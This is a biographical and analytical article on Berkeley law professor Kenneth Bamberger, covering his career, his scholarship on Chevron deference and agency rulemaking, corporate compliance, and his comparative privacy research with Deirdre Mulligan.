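# Kenneth A. Bamberger: career and main works of a Berkeley scholar of technology regulation

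## Who is Kenneth Bamberger, and how did he come to study technology regulation?

Kenneth A. Bamberger teaches law at the University of California, Berkeley, where he holds the Gilbert Foundation chair and helps lead the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology as a faculty co-director. He writes about administrative law (the law on how government bodies make decisions), how companies handle personal information, and the regulation of technology. His most frequent co-author is Deirdre Mulligan of Berkeley's School of Information. The two won the International Association of Privacy Professionals' 2016 Privacy Leadership Award for their book *Privacy on the Ground*, and they have written about how governments buy and use machine learning, which is software that derives its rules from patterns in data.

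In most of this work, Bamberger asks how anyone can hold unelected decision-makers to account. A legislature often sets a broad goal and leaves the real decisions to an agency, to a company that the agency supervises, or to software that one of them has bought. ReligionLink's *Kenneth A. Bamberger*, an entry in a directory of experts for journalists, similarly describes his research as a study of how governments, private actors and technology together regulate behavior and of how to safeguard that power.

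### Harvard, the courts and legal practice

Bamberger earned a bachelor's degree in history from Harvard in 1990. Justia's lawyer directory entry, *Kenneth A. Bamberger*, attributes the degree to Harvard Law School, which is almost certainly a mistake. *Recent Faculty Publications* (2022), Berkeley Law's list of its professors and their writings, gives Harvard University for the bachelor's degree and Harvard Law School only for the law degree. It also lists him as a Henry Fellow at Cambridge University in 1991, on a scholarship that pays for American graduates to study in Britain.

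He finished law school in 1998. While there, he was president of the *Harvard Law Review*, a student-edited journal that publishes work by professors, judges and students. When Barack Obama was elected to the same position, *First Black Elected to Head Harvard's Law Review* (Butterfield, 1990) reported that it was considered the highest student position at the school. Bamberger also published a student note on deference to legislative fact-finding, or how far judges should accept a legislature's account of the facts behind a statute. This is close to his later topic because the judge has to decide how much to trust another institution's reasoning without redoing all the work.

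After graduating, he clerked for Amalya Kearse, a judge on the federal appeals court that covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Law clerks are usually recent graduates who spend about a year researching cases and drafting memoranda and opinions for a judge.

He was also a Bristow Fellow in the Justice Department's Office of the Solicitor General, which represents the federal government before the Supreme Court. The office usually takes four fellows a year for one-year terms. According to the department's *Employment Opportunities*, fellows help draft briefs urging the Supreme Court not to hear cases against the government, write recommendations on which lower-court losses the government should appeal, and help the office's lawyers prepare for oral argument. Many federal cases depend on whether an agency acted lawfully, so fellows see up close how the government defends its agencies' decisions.

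Bamberger clerked for Justice David Souter at the Supreme Court in 2000–01. Some biographies list his Justice Department fellowship after his two clerkships, but Justia places it between them, which fits the usual path. The Office of the Solicitor General has told applicants that fellows typically come from a one-year clerkship with an appeals judge, and the University of Virginia's law school says the fellowships often lead to Supreme Court clerkships. If each earlier post lasted the normal year, he clerked for Kearse in 1998–99 and worked at the Justice Department in 1999–2000. Molly Shaffer Van Houweling, another 1998 Harvard graduate, clerked for Souter alongside him and also became a Berkeley law professor and a director of the same Center.

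He then practiced law in Washington at Wilmer Cutler Pickering Hale and Dorr (WilmerHale), first as an associate and later as counsel, a senior rank below partner. He is a member of the New York and District of Columbia bars but does not currently practice.

### Berkeley, and the turn to technology

Before he began teaching, Bamberger was a visiting researcher at Georgetown University's law school in spring 2004. Berkeley hired him as an assistant professor in 2005 and made him a full professor in 2011. Those dates come from Justia, and they are consistent with the author note to his first major article, which lists him as an assistant professor in November 2006. Justia lists his full professorship as ending in 2016, which suggests that he took the Gilbert chair about then. He held it by 2019.

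That first article shows how an administrative lawyer came to write about technology. In *Regulation as Delegation*, Bamberger (2006) began with agencies' growing use of rules that named a goal and left companies to work out what it required. One of his examples was a Federal Trade Commission rule that requires financial companies to protect the security and confidentiality of customer information. Each company decides which threats matter and what to do about them.

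He thought the trend understandable. Risks differ from one company to the next, so a uniform rule tends to cover too little or to give no useful guidance, and officials cannot easily see what goes on inside a business. But the trend gave people in each company the kind of discretion that administrative law polices in agencies, and lawyers had mostly treated the company as a single rational actor whose inner workings did not matter. He thought they would have to examine those workings to judge whether a company's choices deserved trust. His examples included the supervision of stockbrokers, derivatives trading, the protection of critical infrastructure against terrorism, and data security, which he pursued furthest.

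By 2019 he was working on the design of technology, government use of machine learning, and the effects of digital platforms on markets and consumers. The Berkeley list from 2022 also includes an article on zero-knowledge proofs, written with the cryptographers Ran Canetti and Shafi Goldwasser and two other co-authors. Such a proof lets one party show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, which could help in legal disputes where someone must verify a claim about data that its owner wants to keep secret. Another article, written with Ariel Evan Mayse, is about lessons from Jewish law for privacy in an age of mass data collection.

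His recent writing is blunter about what companies will do with personal data if the law leaves the choice to them. In *Untangling Privacy and Competition*, Bamberger and Corren (2026) argue that competition law cannot rein in the big platforms' data collection. One reason is that a regulator who wants more competition may make a dominant company share its data with rivals, which leaves more companies holding the same personal information. They want direct legal limits on collecting, using and selling it. In his 2006 article, he mostly asked how to improve decisions that regulators had good reason to leave with companies. His emphasis has changed, but the two articles deal with different problems, so calling this a reversal would be too strong.

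### What the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology does

The Center is part of the law school and dates from the mid-1990s. It began with intellectual property, later took on privacy, and now also covers subjects from cybersecurity and biotechnology to artificial intelligence. The Berkeley Center for Law & Technology's *2019-2020 Annual Bulletin* (2019) lists its work as courses, faculty research, conferences and student activities. By then, more than 750 federal judges had attended the intellectual property seminar that the Center runs with the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research and education agency.

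The Center also organizes the Privacy Law Scholars Conference with George Washington University's law school. At the conference, academics and practicing lawyers criticize one another's drafts. Bamberger and Corren thank participants in the 2025 conference for comments on their article. Several law firms co-hosted the Center's events in 2018 and 2019, and its audience includes lawyers who advise technology companies.

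Bamberger is a faculty co-director of the Berkeley Center for Law & Technology, one of the law professors specializing in technology who lead the Center as a group. There were 17 faculty directors in 2019, and *BCLT Faculty*, from a later Center bulletin, counts 18 full-time law faculty. They review the curriculum every year, and the Center supports their research. In 2019 the Center also had a separate executive director, Jim Dempsey. Bamberger's title marks him as one of Berkeley's senior people in the field but gives little indication of how much of the Center's administration he handles.

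### Other posts

Several of his other positions involve Jewish law or Israel. Hebrew University's *Kenneth A. Bamberger*, an older biography, lists him as co-director of the Berkeley Institute for Jewish Law and Israel Studies. The 2022 Berkeley list calls it the Helen Diller Institute for Jewish Law and Israel Studies and lists him as its faculty director. Tel Aviv University's *Prof. Kenneth A. Bamberger* also lists him as academic director of the executive LL.M., a postgraduate law degree that the university offers with Berkeley.

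He has also sat on the advisory boards of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank in Washington, and the Israel Tech Policy Institute. The Forum has recognized his papers five times in its annual awards for privacy research that is useful to policymakers. The awards suggest that people who work on privacy policy read his work, but they are weaker evidence of its quality because he has advised the Forum.

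In fall 2017 the US Department of Commerce and the European Commission put Bamberger on their list of arbitrators for the EU–US Privacy Shield. The Privacy Shield allowed American companies to receive personal data from the European Union if they promised to protect it, and the arbitrators were to resolve complaints that other channels had not settled. The EU's Court of Justice struck it down in July 2020.

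Bamberger certainly holds two of these posts in 2026, the Gilbert chair and the co-directorship of the Center. The author note to his May 2026 Iowa Law Review article with Corren lists both, as does the journal's page on him, *Kenneth A. Bamberger*. Such notes are short, so he may well still hold the others. But the evidence for the Diller Institute is from 2022, and the biographies that mention the LL.M. and the advisory boards are undated.

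### How American agencies make rules

Readers need some familiarity with ordinary agency procedure to follow his arguments. An administrative agency is a government body, such as the Federal Trade Commission, that carries out statutes by making rules and deciding cases. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets out how federal agencies do this and how courts review them. For most binding rules, the agency must first publish a proposal and invite written comments from anyone. It must consider the comments before it issues the final rule, and explain the rule's basis and purpose. Public comment lets outsiders correct the agency's facts and gives the people who will live under the rule a say before it binds them. The American Constitution Society's *Rethinking Admin Law* (2019) describes public comment and judicial review as protections that Congress built in to keep agencies fair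 and attentive to evidence. The Society is an advocacy group with a stake in defending agencies, but few administrative lawyers would dispute its account of the purpose. Someone harmed by the final rule can usually challenge it in court. One ground is that the rule is "arbitrary and capricious". Judges then examine whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and serious objections, and whether its explanation connects the evidence to the rule it chose. They are not supposed to ask whether they would have picked the same policy. If the agency's reasons are inadequate, the court can set the rule aside, and the agency may try again with better ones.

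## What did he argue about courts, agencies and regulated companies?

Judges find it harder to leave the choice to the agency when the parties disagree about what the statute means, because interpreting statutes is traditionally the judge's job. From 1984 to 2024, federal courts handled many such disputes through Chevron deference, named after *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*. If a statute was unclear, they accepted a reasonable reading by the agency that administered it. The theory was that Congress had chosen the agency to settle the point by writing unclearly and putting it in charge.

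Judges applied the rule in two steps. At step one, they used the ordinary tools of interpretation, such as the statute's wording, structure and purpose, to decide whether Congress had settled the question. If it had, they enforced that answer whatever the agency thought. If it hadn't, they moved to step two and upheld the agency's reading if it was reasonable, even if they preferred another.

In his early work on courts, Bamberger tried to make this arrangement work properly. He took Chevron itself for granted, which matters a good deal now that the Supreme Court has overruled it.

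### When a court reads the statute first

"Provisional Precedent" addresses cases in which a court must interpret an unclear statute before the agency has taken a formal position. Under the normal rule of precedent (stare decisis), the court's reading binds later courts, so the agency loses a choice that Congress meant it to have. Bamberger published the paper in the *New York University Law Review* (volume 77, number 5) in 2002, three years before Berkeley hired him. The problem had become more pressing in 2001, when the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Mead* that many informal agency interpretations did not qualify for Chevron deference. Judges would now more often face an unclear statute with no agency reading that they had to accept.

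His solution was to let a court's reading of an unclear regulatory statute stand only until the agency adopted a binding one of its own. He borrowed the idea from the way federal courts handle state law. A federal judge may have to decide a contract dispute that depends on an unsettled point of California law. If California's Supreme Court later takes a different view, its view prevails from then on, and nobody thinks it has improperly overruled the federal judge, who was only filling in for it. Bamberger thought a court reading such a statute was filling in for the agency in much the same way.

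The Supreme Court faced this question in 2005 in *Brand X*, a dispute over cable internet. *Retroactivity Analysis After Brand X* recounts that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had first held that cable modem service included a "telecommunications service" under the Communications Act of 1934. That label could bring common-carrier duties, which broadly require serving all customers on fair terms. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) then concluded that cable modem service was not a telecommunications service. When the issue came back to the Ninth Circuit, the judges kept their earlier reading.

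The Supreme Court reversed. It held that a court's earlier reading of a statute overrides an agency's later one only if the court had found the statute clear. If the court had only picked the best reading of an unclear statute, the agency could pick another. Sze (2016), in *Did X Mark the Spot?*, describes this as a power to annul the precedent's binding effect.

In a dissent that Merrill quotes in *Prof. Thomas Merrill on "Does Chevron Mandate Brand X?"*, Justice Antonin Scalia called the result a "breathtaking novelty: judicial decisions subject to reversal by executive officers" and thought it probably unconstitutional. Doerfler (2014) explains in *Mead as (Mostly) Moot* that the majority answered with the comparison to state law. Bamberger had made the same comparison three years earlier, though that alone does not show that the justices took it from him.

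He gave his own reply to Scalia in *Chevron's Two Steps* (2009), written with Peter Strauss, an administrative law professor at Columbia. They argued that Scalia had wrongly assumed that the first court to read an unclear statute makes law. If Congress gave the agency the choice of meaning, the court has no authority to make that choice permanently. The court resolves only the case before it, so the agency overrules nothing if it later chooses a different meaning. The court's finding about the limits of the agency's choice does bind the agency, so if a court holds that the statute cannot have a certain meaning, the agency cannot adopt that meaning later.

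The reply works if unclear wording in a statute grants power to the agency. If it doesn't, there is no reason to treat the first court's reading as temporary, and Scalia's objection still stands.

Doerfler accepts the premise and takes the comparison with state law further than Bamberger did. When federal judges apply state law, they try to predict what the state's highest court would decide rather than choose the rule they consider best. Doerfler therefore thinks a court that interprets a statute before the agency does should predict the agency's reading, usually by looking at its legal briefs. But that would give informal agency statements most of the weight that *Mead* had denied them. If the comparison is sound, it may justify more deference than Bamberger had asked for.

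Agencies gained less from *Brand X* than they seemed likely to. Merrill counts six Supreme Court decisions in which an agency's reading of a statute conflicted with an earlier judicial one, and the agency won only in *Brand X*. The other five involved the Supreme Court's own precedents, which the justices were apparently unwilling to treat as provisional, as they had a lower court's reading in *Brand X*. In a 2012 tax case, for example, they stood by a 1958 decision even though the 1958 opinion had conceded that the provision was not unambiguous.

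The cable dispute also shows the drawback of flexibility. The FCC freed internet providers from common-carrier duties under George W. Bush, imposed those duties under Obama, removed them under Trump and restored them under Biden in 2024. Merrill thought judges could keep the doctrine and still limit such reversals by demanding better reasons for each change and refusing deference to an agency that kept changing its position.

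### Did Chevron have one step or two?

*Chevron's Two Steps* was a reply to two Harvard law professors who thought judges were asking one question twice. In *Chevron Has Only One Step*, Stephenson and Vermeule (2009) picture the possible readings of a statute as points on a line. The reading the judge likes best sits within a zone of readings the judge considers plausible. An agency wins only if it chooses a reading inside that zone, so the judge doesn't need to settle first whether the zone contains one reading or many.

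Stephenson and Vermeule's example is the Supreme Court's 2000 decision that the Food and Drug Administration could not regulate tobacco. The Court decided the case at step one, holding that Congress had settled the question. For the same reasons, it could just as easily have called the statute unclear and the agency's reading unreasonable. Some lawyers tried to preserve step two by making it a test of the agency's reasoning. Stephenson and Vermeule replied that courts already tested that reasoning through ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious review.

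Bamberger and Strauss conceded much of this. They agreed that finding the zone's edges was a single task for the judge, and they placed all of it in step one. They were concerned with what the judge has to write down. If a court upholds an agency's reading as "reasonable" and says no more, it might mean that the statute requires that reading or only that the statute allows it. The difference may not matter to the winning agency, but it will matter to its successor, because after *Brand X* an agency could change a reading that the statute merely allowed but not one that a court had found the statute to require.

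Bamberger and Strauss gave real examples of the confusion. In *Edelman v. Lynchburg College*, a 2002 employment case, the Supreme Court upheld an agency's reading and added that it would have reached the same one by itself, which left unclear whether the statute's meaning was now fixed. In *Rapanos v. United States* (2006), four justices rejected the Army Corps of Engineers' broad reading of the Clean Water Act and adopted what they considered the only plausible one. Chief Justice Roberts, one of the four, wrote separately that the Corps could have had room to choose if it had made a proper rule. Bamberger and Strauss admitted that the one-step proposal had not caused this confusion, but they thought it would encourage more.

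Stephenson and Vermeule had argued that under their test, too, an earlier decision binds the agency only if the court clearly placed the agency's new reading outside the zone of permissible readings. This seems logically right, and it means that *Brand X* did not strictly require two steps. The case for keeping them rests on judges' habits. Judges often skip the question of whether a statute is unclear when they can, and requiring them to answer it gives the agency a usable record.

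The available data don't resolve this. Stephenson and Vermeule cite Orin Kerr's study of more than 200 appeals court decisions from 1995 and 1996, in which judges merged the steps in 28 percent of Chevron applications. Agencies won 78 percent of the time when judges merged the steps and 71 percent when they kept them apart. Merging therefore doesn't appear to have hurt agencies in the cases being decided, but Bamberger and Strauss were worried about what agencies could do afterwards, which Kerr's win rates don't measure.

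Bamberger had already proposed another use for step two. Judges have long read unclear statutes in line with background values, using presumptions known as normative canons. For example, they avoid readings that raise constitutional doubts or harm Native American tribes. Most courts let these presumptions override the agency's view, while a minority, including the Ninth Circuit, deferred to the agency. In *Normative Canons in the Review of Administrative Policymaking*, Bamberger (2008) rejected both positions because agencies differ so much in how seriously they take such values. One may have consulted the affected tribes at length, while another may never have considered them. He wanted judges to examine the agency's expertise, its procedure and the result, and to uphold the reading if it dealt with the value adequately. Otherwise they would apply the canon, strike the reading down and return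 the question to the agency without choosing a final meaning themselves. This would reward agencies for considering these values but make outcomes less predictable. Stephenson and Vermeule objected that judges could run the same case-by-case test without any step two. That is a fair criticism of where Bamberger put the test, but it doesn't undermine his reason for wanting one.

### What Loper Bright changed

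In June 2024 the Supreme Court overruled Chevron in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority that the APA requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. They may learn from the agency's view, especially if the agency has held it consistently for a long time, but they may not accept it just because the statute is unclear.

Bamberger and Strauss had anticipated the APA problem and addressed it in their last footnote. The Act tells courts to decide all questions of law. The two argued that judges do this when they determine how much authority a statute gives an agency, and that the agency's use of that authority is a separate matter. The Court did not accept that unclear wording gives an agency such authority.

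"Provisional Precedent" lost the most force. If a judge's reading is simply what the statute means, the agency has no later choice for the judge to protect, and *Brand X* no longer has a basis. The cable dispute ended in January 2025, when the federal appeals court in Cincinnati interpreted the communications statute itself and struck down the Biden FCC's rule. The debate over whether *Chevron* has one step or two is now mainly of historical interest. Courts can no longer apply Bamberger's test for normative canons at step two, although an agency that ignored an important value might still lose for having reasoned badly.

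Part of his account survives *Loper Bright*, which recognized that Congress can deliberately give an agency discretion, for instance by telling it to set "reasonable" limits. Judges then mark the boundaries of that discretion and check that the agency reasoned properly within them. This is close to the division of labor that Bamberger and Strauss described, but judges must now find a grant of authority in the statute, and a lack of clarity is not enough. The decision also left arbitrary-and-capricious review in place.

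The Court added that its earlier decisions upholding agency actions under Chevron remain binding, and that reliance on Chevron is not enough reason on its own to overrule one. Lawyers still disagree about how much this protects old rules. *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright*, a study published since the ruling, presents evidence that the Court exaggerated how often regulations swing back and forth. It concludes that judges should need an extraordinary justification to abandon a precedent that upheld a regulation under Chevron. If its findings are right, the FCC's repeated reversals were not typical.

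Murphy (2017), in *Abandon Chevron and Modernize Stare Decisis for the Administrative State*, made a proposal that might have kept some of the flexibility Bamberger wanted. He proposed dropping *Chevron* and loosening precedent, so that a court could give up its old reading when the agency came up with a better one. The court would still have the last word, which fits *Loper Bright* better than provisional precedent does. But the proposal needs judges who are willing to revise their own precedents, and Merrill's tally gives little reason to expect many Supreme Court justices to do so.

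### Why well-run companies miss risks

The Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* weakened Bamberger's work on companies less than his work on courts and agencies. In *Regulation as Delegation*, he used the term "regulatory delegation" for rules that leave the details to companies. He borrowed from administrative law mainly the demand that decision-makers explain themselves to outsiders, which *Loper Bright* did not weaken.

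He was looking for a problem that fines would not fix, and he found one in how companies handle information. No employee can pay attention to everything, so companies divide the work and give each unit its own targets. Employees develop routines that let them recognize a familiar situation and respond quickly. Reports go up the hierarchy in a standard form, and each manager shortens them for the next. This works well for information that comes up often and bears on the company's main goals, but badly for a faint, unfamiliar warning about something else, which is often what a regulator wants the company to notice. Someone fits the warning into a known category, reads it in the most reassuring way, or cuts it because the boss is busy. The report that reaches the top may then omit the warning, even though nobody lied.

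Workers' routines can also hide a danger by compensating for it. Bamberger's main example is the Nut Island sewage plant in Boston Harbor, whose close-knit staff took pride in keeping an underfunded plant running. When the pumps wore out, the workers used more lubricant, which ended up in the harbor. When grit threatened to clog the tanks, they limited how much sewage came in. The excess went into the sea untreated, and nobody recorded it as an overflow because it had never entered the plant. Managers saw a team that stayed on budget and caused no trouble, so they turned to other problems.

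The Nut Island story is vivid but fits his thesis slightly awkwardly. Nut Island belonged to a state agency, so no one there was pursuing a profit, and Bamberger took the whole account from a single article in *Harvard Business Review*. The story supports the claim that a devoted team can hide risks from itself, but it is weaker evidence on whether companies are especially prone to this.

For companies, Bamberger relied on research by legal sociologists, who had found that employers often responded to discrimination law by setting up a complaints procedure that looked good to outsiders but changed little in the workplace. He thought this was likely whenever a legal goal interfered with a company's normal business. Heavier penalties may not help much, because managers who believe they already comply see no reason to change.

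He proposed three remedies. One was to make named senior executives examine a risk regularly and publish their conclusions. He called this "attention regulation" and found a partial model in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting fraud at Enron. Section 404 of the Act requires managers to assess the company's controls over its financial reporting every year. The form of the review matters because psychologists had found that people think harder when they must justify a decision to an audience whose views they don't know. If they know exactly what the reviewer will check, they tend to do only enough to pass.

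Another remedy was to bring in outsiders who work with the company but don't share its habits, such as insurers or independent auditors. When the Ethics Resource Center, a nonprofit, surveyed a defense contractor that had met its formal legal requirements, 56 percent of employees said they had seen what they feared was misconduct or another compliance problem, but comparatively few had reported it. Employees trusted their coworkers but doubted that supervisors would take a complaint seriously. An ordinary audit or a regulator's inspection would not easily have revealed this.

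Finally, he wanted agencies to act more like teachers and to keep working with companies after issuing a rule. Once the two sides agree on what counts as compliance, both can stop thinking about whether complying still reduces the risk.

The best numbers in the article concern the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Of the companies that reported inadequate controls once section 404 took effect, 94 percent had certified them as effective in the previous quarter. Something about the new process clearly exposed problems that executives had missed or ignored. But auditors had also begun to check the controls, and the government was bringing well-publicized prosecutions, so the figure doesn't prove that executives were thinking more carefully. They may have just been more afraid. Bamberger did not try to weigh the benefits against the Act's costs, which one estimate put at $35 billion for American companies.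 Apart from such figures, he drew mostly on existing studies of organizations and a few telephone interviews with compliance specialists. He and Mulligan later interviewed privacy officers, which gave him much more evidence of his own.

### When the software interprets the law

Many companies now manage these duties with software. Bamberger's central claim in "Technologies of Compliance" (2010) is that programmers interpret the law when they turn it into code, which adds another layer of decisions. Caroline Bradley, a law professor, reviewed the paper before publication for Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars recommend new work.

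In bank risk management, for example, a regulator may tell a bank to hold enough capital to cover its likely losses and let the bank estimate those losses. A programmer then has to decide how many years of past prices the bank's model will use and how big a loss should trigger a warning. Each decision settles part of what "enough" means. The regulator may have chosen a broad principle so that the bank would use its judgment, but the bank's staff actually follow fixed rules, which its managers may not fully understand and the regulator may never see. Bamberger also thought that the various experts who build such a system communicate poorly with one another, and together these problems can make the system itself a source of risk.

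He wanted more openness about how these systems work, and regulators with enough technical skill to examine them. He also wanted regulators and companies to keep developing the systems together, with room for human judgment. Bradley called the article essential reading. The 2008 financial crisis had set off a debate about new institutions and new rules, and Bradley thought most participants had overlooked the software banks would use to apply those rules.

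Bradley's review is wholly favorable, which is normal for a journal that exists to recommend things, and it does not test the argument. It mentions Britain's Turner Review of the crisis, which found that regulators had gone along with banks' excessive reliance on mathematical models. That finding supports Bamberger's worry about automation in general, but it isn't direct evidence that programmers had changed what the law required, and Bradley reports no comparison of the code with the rules behind it. Bamberger later raised a similar concern about governments that let software vendors make policy for them.

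## What did Bamberger and Mulligan find about how companies handle privacy?

Bamberger studied how companies work internally with Deirdre Mulligan, who ran Berkeley's technology law clinic when they began and later moved to the university's School of Information. By 2007 they had drafted a national study of chief privacy officers, the executives responsible for how companies handle personal information.

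Mulligan has since worked in government too. FedScoop's *Deirdre Mulligan appointed White House deputy chief technology officer for policy* reports that the Biden administration appointed her. By August 2023, according to Axios (2023), she was the principal deputy, with three other deputies under her, and nobody had yet been nominated for the top job. The post is in the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to ACM, a professional society for computer scientists.

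### A first study, inside government

Bamberger and Mulligan's first joint article, *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (2008), seems to have grown out of the privacy officer project, but it looked at federal agencies instead of companies. Since 2002 Congress has required agencies to write a privacy impact assessment before they build or buy a system that holds personal information. Under White House guidance, the assessment must set out the risks, the alternatives and the reasons for the final design.

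Bamberger and Mulligan compared how two departments assessed the same technology, a radio-readable chip. The State Department wanted the chips in passports, and its seven-paragraph assessment discussed neither risks nor alternatives. The Department of Homeland Security, which wanted them in foreign visitors' entry forms, wrote 48 single-spaced pages on how the system worked, what could go wrong and what the department would do about it.

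Both departments faced the same statute, so Bamberger and Mulligan looked for the explanation in the departments' structure, culture and expertise. That is a plausible reading of two cases, but Homeland Security is an odd model because, by its own figures, it lacked a compliant assessment for 76 percent of the systems that needed one, the worst rate among the laggards the article names. The good assessment may be due more to a few people in one program than to the department.

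### Weak American laws and growing privacy departments

American companies' growing attention to privacy was harder to explain, because the United States has no general privacy statute. Separate laws cover areas such as credit reports and health records, and some industries have no specific rules. Critics expected companies to neglect privacy under this system, and in 1994 the management scholar H. Jeff Smith had found such neglect at seven companies. Executives left privacy to middle managers, who improvised. Smith blamed the vagueness of American law. Congress never passed the general statute that many critics wanted, yet by 2012 numerous companies had chief privacy officers, and the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) had more than 12,000 members.

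In *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), Bamberger and Mulligan tried to explain the change. They asked academics, lawyers, regulators, advocates and journalists to name the field's leading privacy officers, then interviewed those officers, usually in person and for about two hours. Mondaq's *Minding the Gap* gives the number of companies as nine.

The officers treated privacy statutes as a minimum and put more effort into working out what customers would expect, because the statutes left so many questions open. A device might send out data legally and with its owner's knowledge, yet still reveal the owner's location or need for a particular medical treatment. A company can't decide whether to build such a device by following a rule about notice and consent.

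The privacy officers credited much of their importance to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and it had begun to use that power even against companies that had told customers something about what they were doing. A company could therefore follow every specific privacy statute and still not know whether it was safe from FTC action. State laws added to the pressure. Forty-five states required companies to tell people when a security breach had exposed their information, so lapses that might have stayed private became news and got the attention of boards.

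This uncertainty gave privacy officers power, because their bosses couldn't easily judge the work and left it to the specialist. One officer's bosses asked for "a wonderful privacy program" and wanted the officer to tell them what that meant. The officers spent about half their time with people outside the company. Within the company, they relied on trained staff in each business unit to catch problems while a product was still being designed. One officer had 20 people working only on privacy and directed another 300 in the business units.

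Much of this account comes from people with a stake in it. A privacy officer who says the job calls for judgment and seniority is also making a case for a bigger budget. Bamberger and Mulligan partly guarded against this by reading organization charts and internal documents and talking to managers and engineers at the same companies.

### Five countries, two strong performers

Bamberger and Mulligan then studied the same questions in Europe. *Privacy in Europe* (2013) reported first results from Germany, Spain and France, and their 2015 book, *Privacy on the Ground*, added the United Kingdom. They again chose privacy officers by reputation, and most worked for large companies. The 2013 article drew on just over 60 interviews. They told the privacy scholar Daniel Solove that the book drew on more than 100, including interviews with engineers and regulators.

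The four European countries differed in how their companies handled privacy, even though all four had written the same 1995 EU directive into national law. The results therefore didn't fit a simple contrast between Europe and America. In *The Modern Privacy Function*, Mulligan and Bamberger called it surprising that privacy officers had the most power in Germany and the United States, whose regulation had so little in common.

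German law requires companies above a certain size to appoint a data protection officer, and it protects that person's job and independence. Works councils, which represent employees, can also block systems that monitor staff. The officers' influence had grown recently although the statute hadn't changed, which they attributed to publicity, penalties and data breaches. At one company, a software project got no money until the privacy office approved it. But the legal requirement doesn't guarantee this kind of influence. A privacy officer at another company, based outside Germany, discovered that the company had outsourced the German post to a contractor whose name the officer didn't know.

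In Spain the regulator could impose large fines, and privacy officers worked mainly to avoid them. Many thought full compliance was impossible. One kept a dashboard that showed the company was 82 percent compliant and treated the other 18 percent as an accepted risk. Another said that companies with millions of customers budgeted for fines as they would for a tax. Technology companies took privacy itself more seriously and were copying programs they had seen abroad.

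French privacy officers looked to their regulator, the CNIL, for almost everything. Its instructions were so precise that an authorization might list each permitted item of data separately, down to first name, last name and gender. One officer wished it would approve categories instead, because using any item not on the list put the company in breach. Although the French companies had a reputation for leading the field, more than a third had only just created a company-wide privacy post or still lacked one.

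British privacy officers came from lower levels of management, and their companies built privacy into business decisions less than leading German and American companies did. In all three countries with weaker privacy practices, Bamberger and Mulligan saw the leading companies moving toward the German and American approach.

### Why less specific rules might work better

Bamberger and Mulligan trace the difference largely to who has to interpret the rules. When a regulator specifies which databases to register and what a consent form must contain, the regulator holds most of the expertise. The company needs someone to handle the paperwork, often a fairly junior lawyer who has little reason to take part in product design. A broader legal duty requires someone at the company to work out what it means for each new product, which takes a specialist who knows the business and is senior enough to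 influence decisions. The finding supports Bamberger's earlier case for regulatory delegation.

German law is much more detailed than the FTC's mandate, but companies still had to interpret it, and German regulators mostly advised them and could not issue binding regulations. A French privacy officer who knew all four countries in the 2013 article thought that people in them meant different things by "compliance". The Germans meant running a good program, so they felt they could comply. The French and Spanish meant satisfying a long list of formal requirements, and some doubted that anyone could comply.

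Bamberger and Mulligan argue that an open rule works when people who can cause trouble for a company keep asking what the rule means. American companies had the FTC, advocacy groups and the press to worry about, while German ones had works councils and a data protection officer they couldn't easily dismiss. Vagueness can't be the whole explanation, because Smith had found in 1994 that companies neglected privacy when the law was vague. Penguin's page for the paperback, *Privacy on the Ground* (2024), makes the argument sound simpler than it is by contrasting countries that have "more ambiguous regulation" with "rule-bound" ones.

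Five countries are too few to separate these causes. Spain passed its first data privacy law only in 1992, about two decades after the early laws in Germany, France and the United States, so its companies had less time to learn. Spanish technology companies were also building better programs than other Spanish companies under the same detailed rules, which suggests that the industry matters as well as the law. In 2013 Bamberger and Mulligan called their explanations early hypotheses, and that still seems about right.

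### How far the leaders' accounts can be trusted

Bamberger and Mulligan spoke at the IAPP's annual summit in April 2016, the year of their award. In IAPP's *Bamberger, Mulligan talk ‘Privacy on the Ground’* (2016), Mulligan tells the audience what earlier debates about privacy law had overlooked: "They missed you." Privacy professionals understandably liked a book that put them at the center of its account. The IAPP had also helped with the European research. The award shows that people in the field recognized that account, but not that it holds for companies in general.

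Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed acknowledged leaders in privacy because other companies look to them for good practice, and they said plainly that the answers would not generalize. They also did not design the research to measure how well any company protected privacy. In their work, a "strong" program has senior people, enough staff and a part in product decisions. Such a program may make customers' data safer, but the interviews don't establish that.

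Their best evidence on results comes from Yahoo. In 2004 the company gave Chinese authorities information about the journalist Shi Tao, who went to prison. Several years later it fought the US National Security Agency's demands for customer data in a secret court. Bamberger and Mulligan told Solove that the law had not changed in between, while Yahoo had strengthened its privacy staff and set up a human rights program. But Yahoo's leaders had also been called moral "pygmies" at a congressional hearing, and that humiliation could explain both the stronger privacy staff and the decision to fight the agency's demands.

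For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), Ari Waldman, then a law professor at New York Law School, interviewed engineers and other technologists at American companies, from start-ups to leading technology firms, along with lawyers who draft privacy notices. He also observed product development. Many of the people he interviewed thought privacy meant giving users notice, and many equated it with encryption. Few engineers remembered ever meeting with a lawyer or privacy specialist to discuss their work. The products reflected the engineers' narrower understanding of privacy, even if the companies' privacy officers had a broader one.

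This is awkward for the book, which treats the spread of privacy expertise into design teams as a mark of a good program. But it doesn't refute the book, because Waldman called his results preliminary and the start-ups he studied differ greatly from Bamberger and Mulligan's large companies. Both accounts could be accurate if well-run programs are rare. Waldman also found that companies did better at building privacy into design after a regulator had taken tough action against them, which fits what the privacy officers said about the FTC. He presented his work as a continuation of Bamberger and Mulligan's and thanked them both. The IAPP gave his paper an award too.

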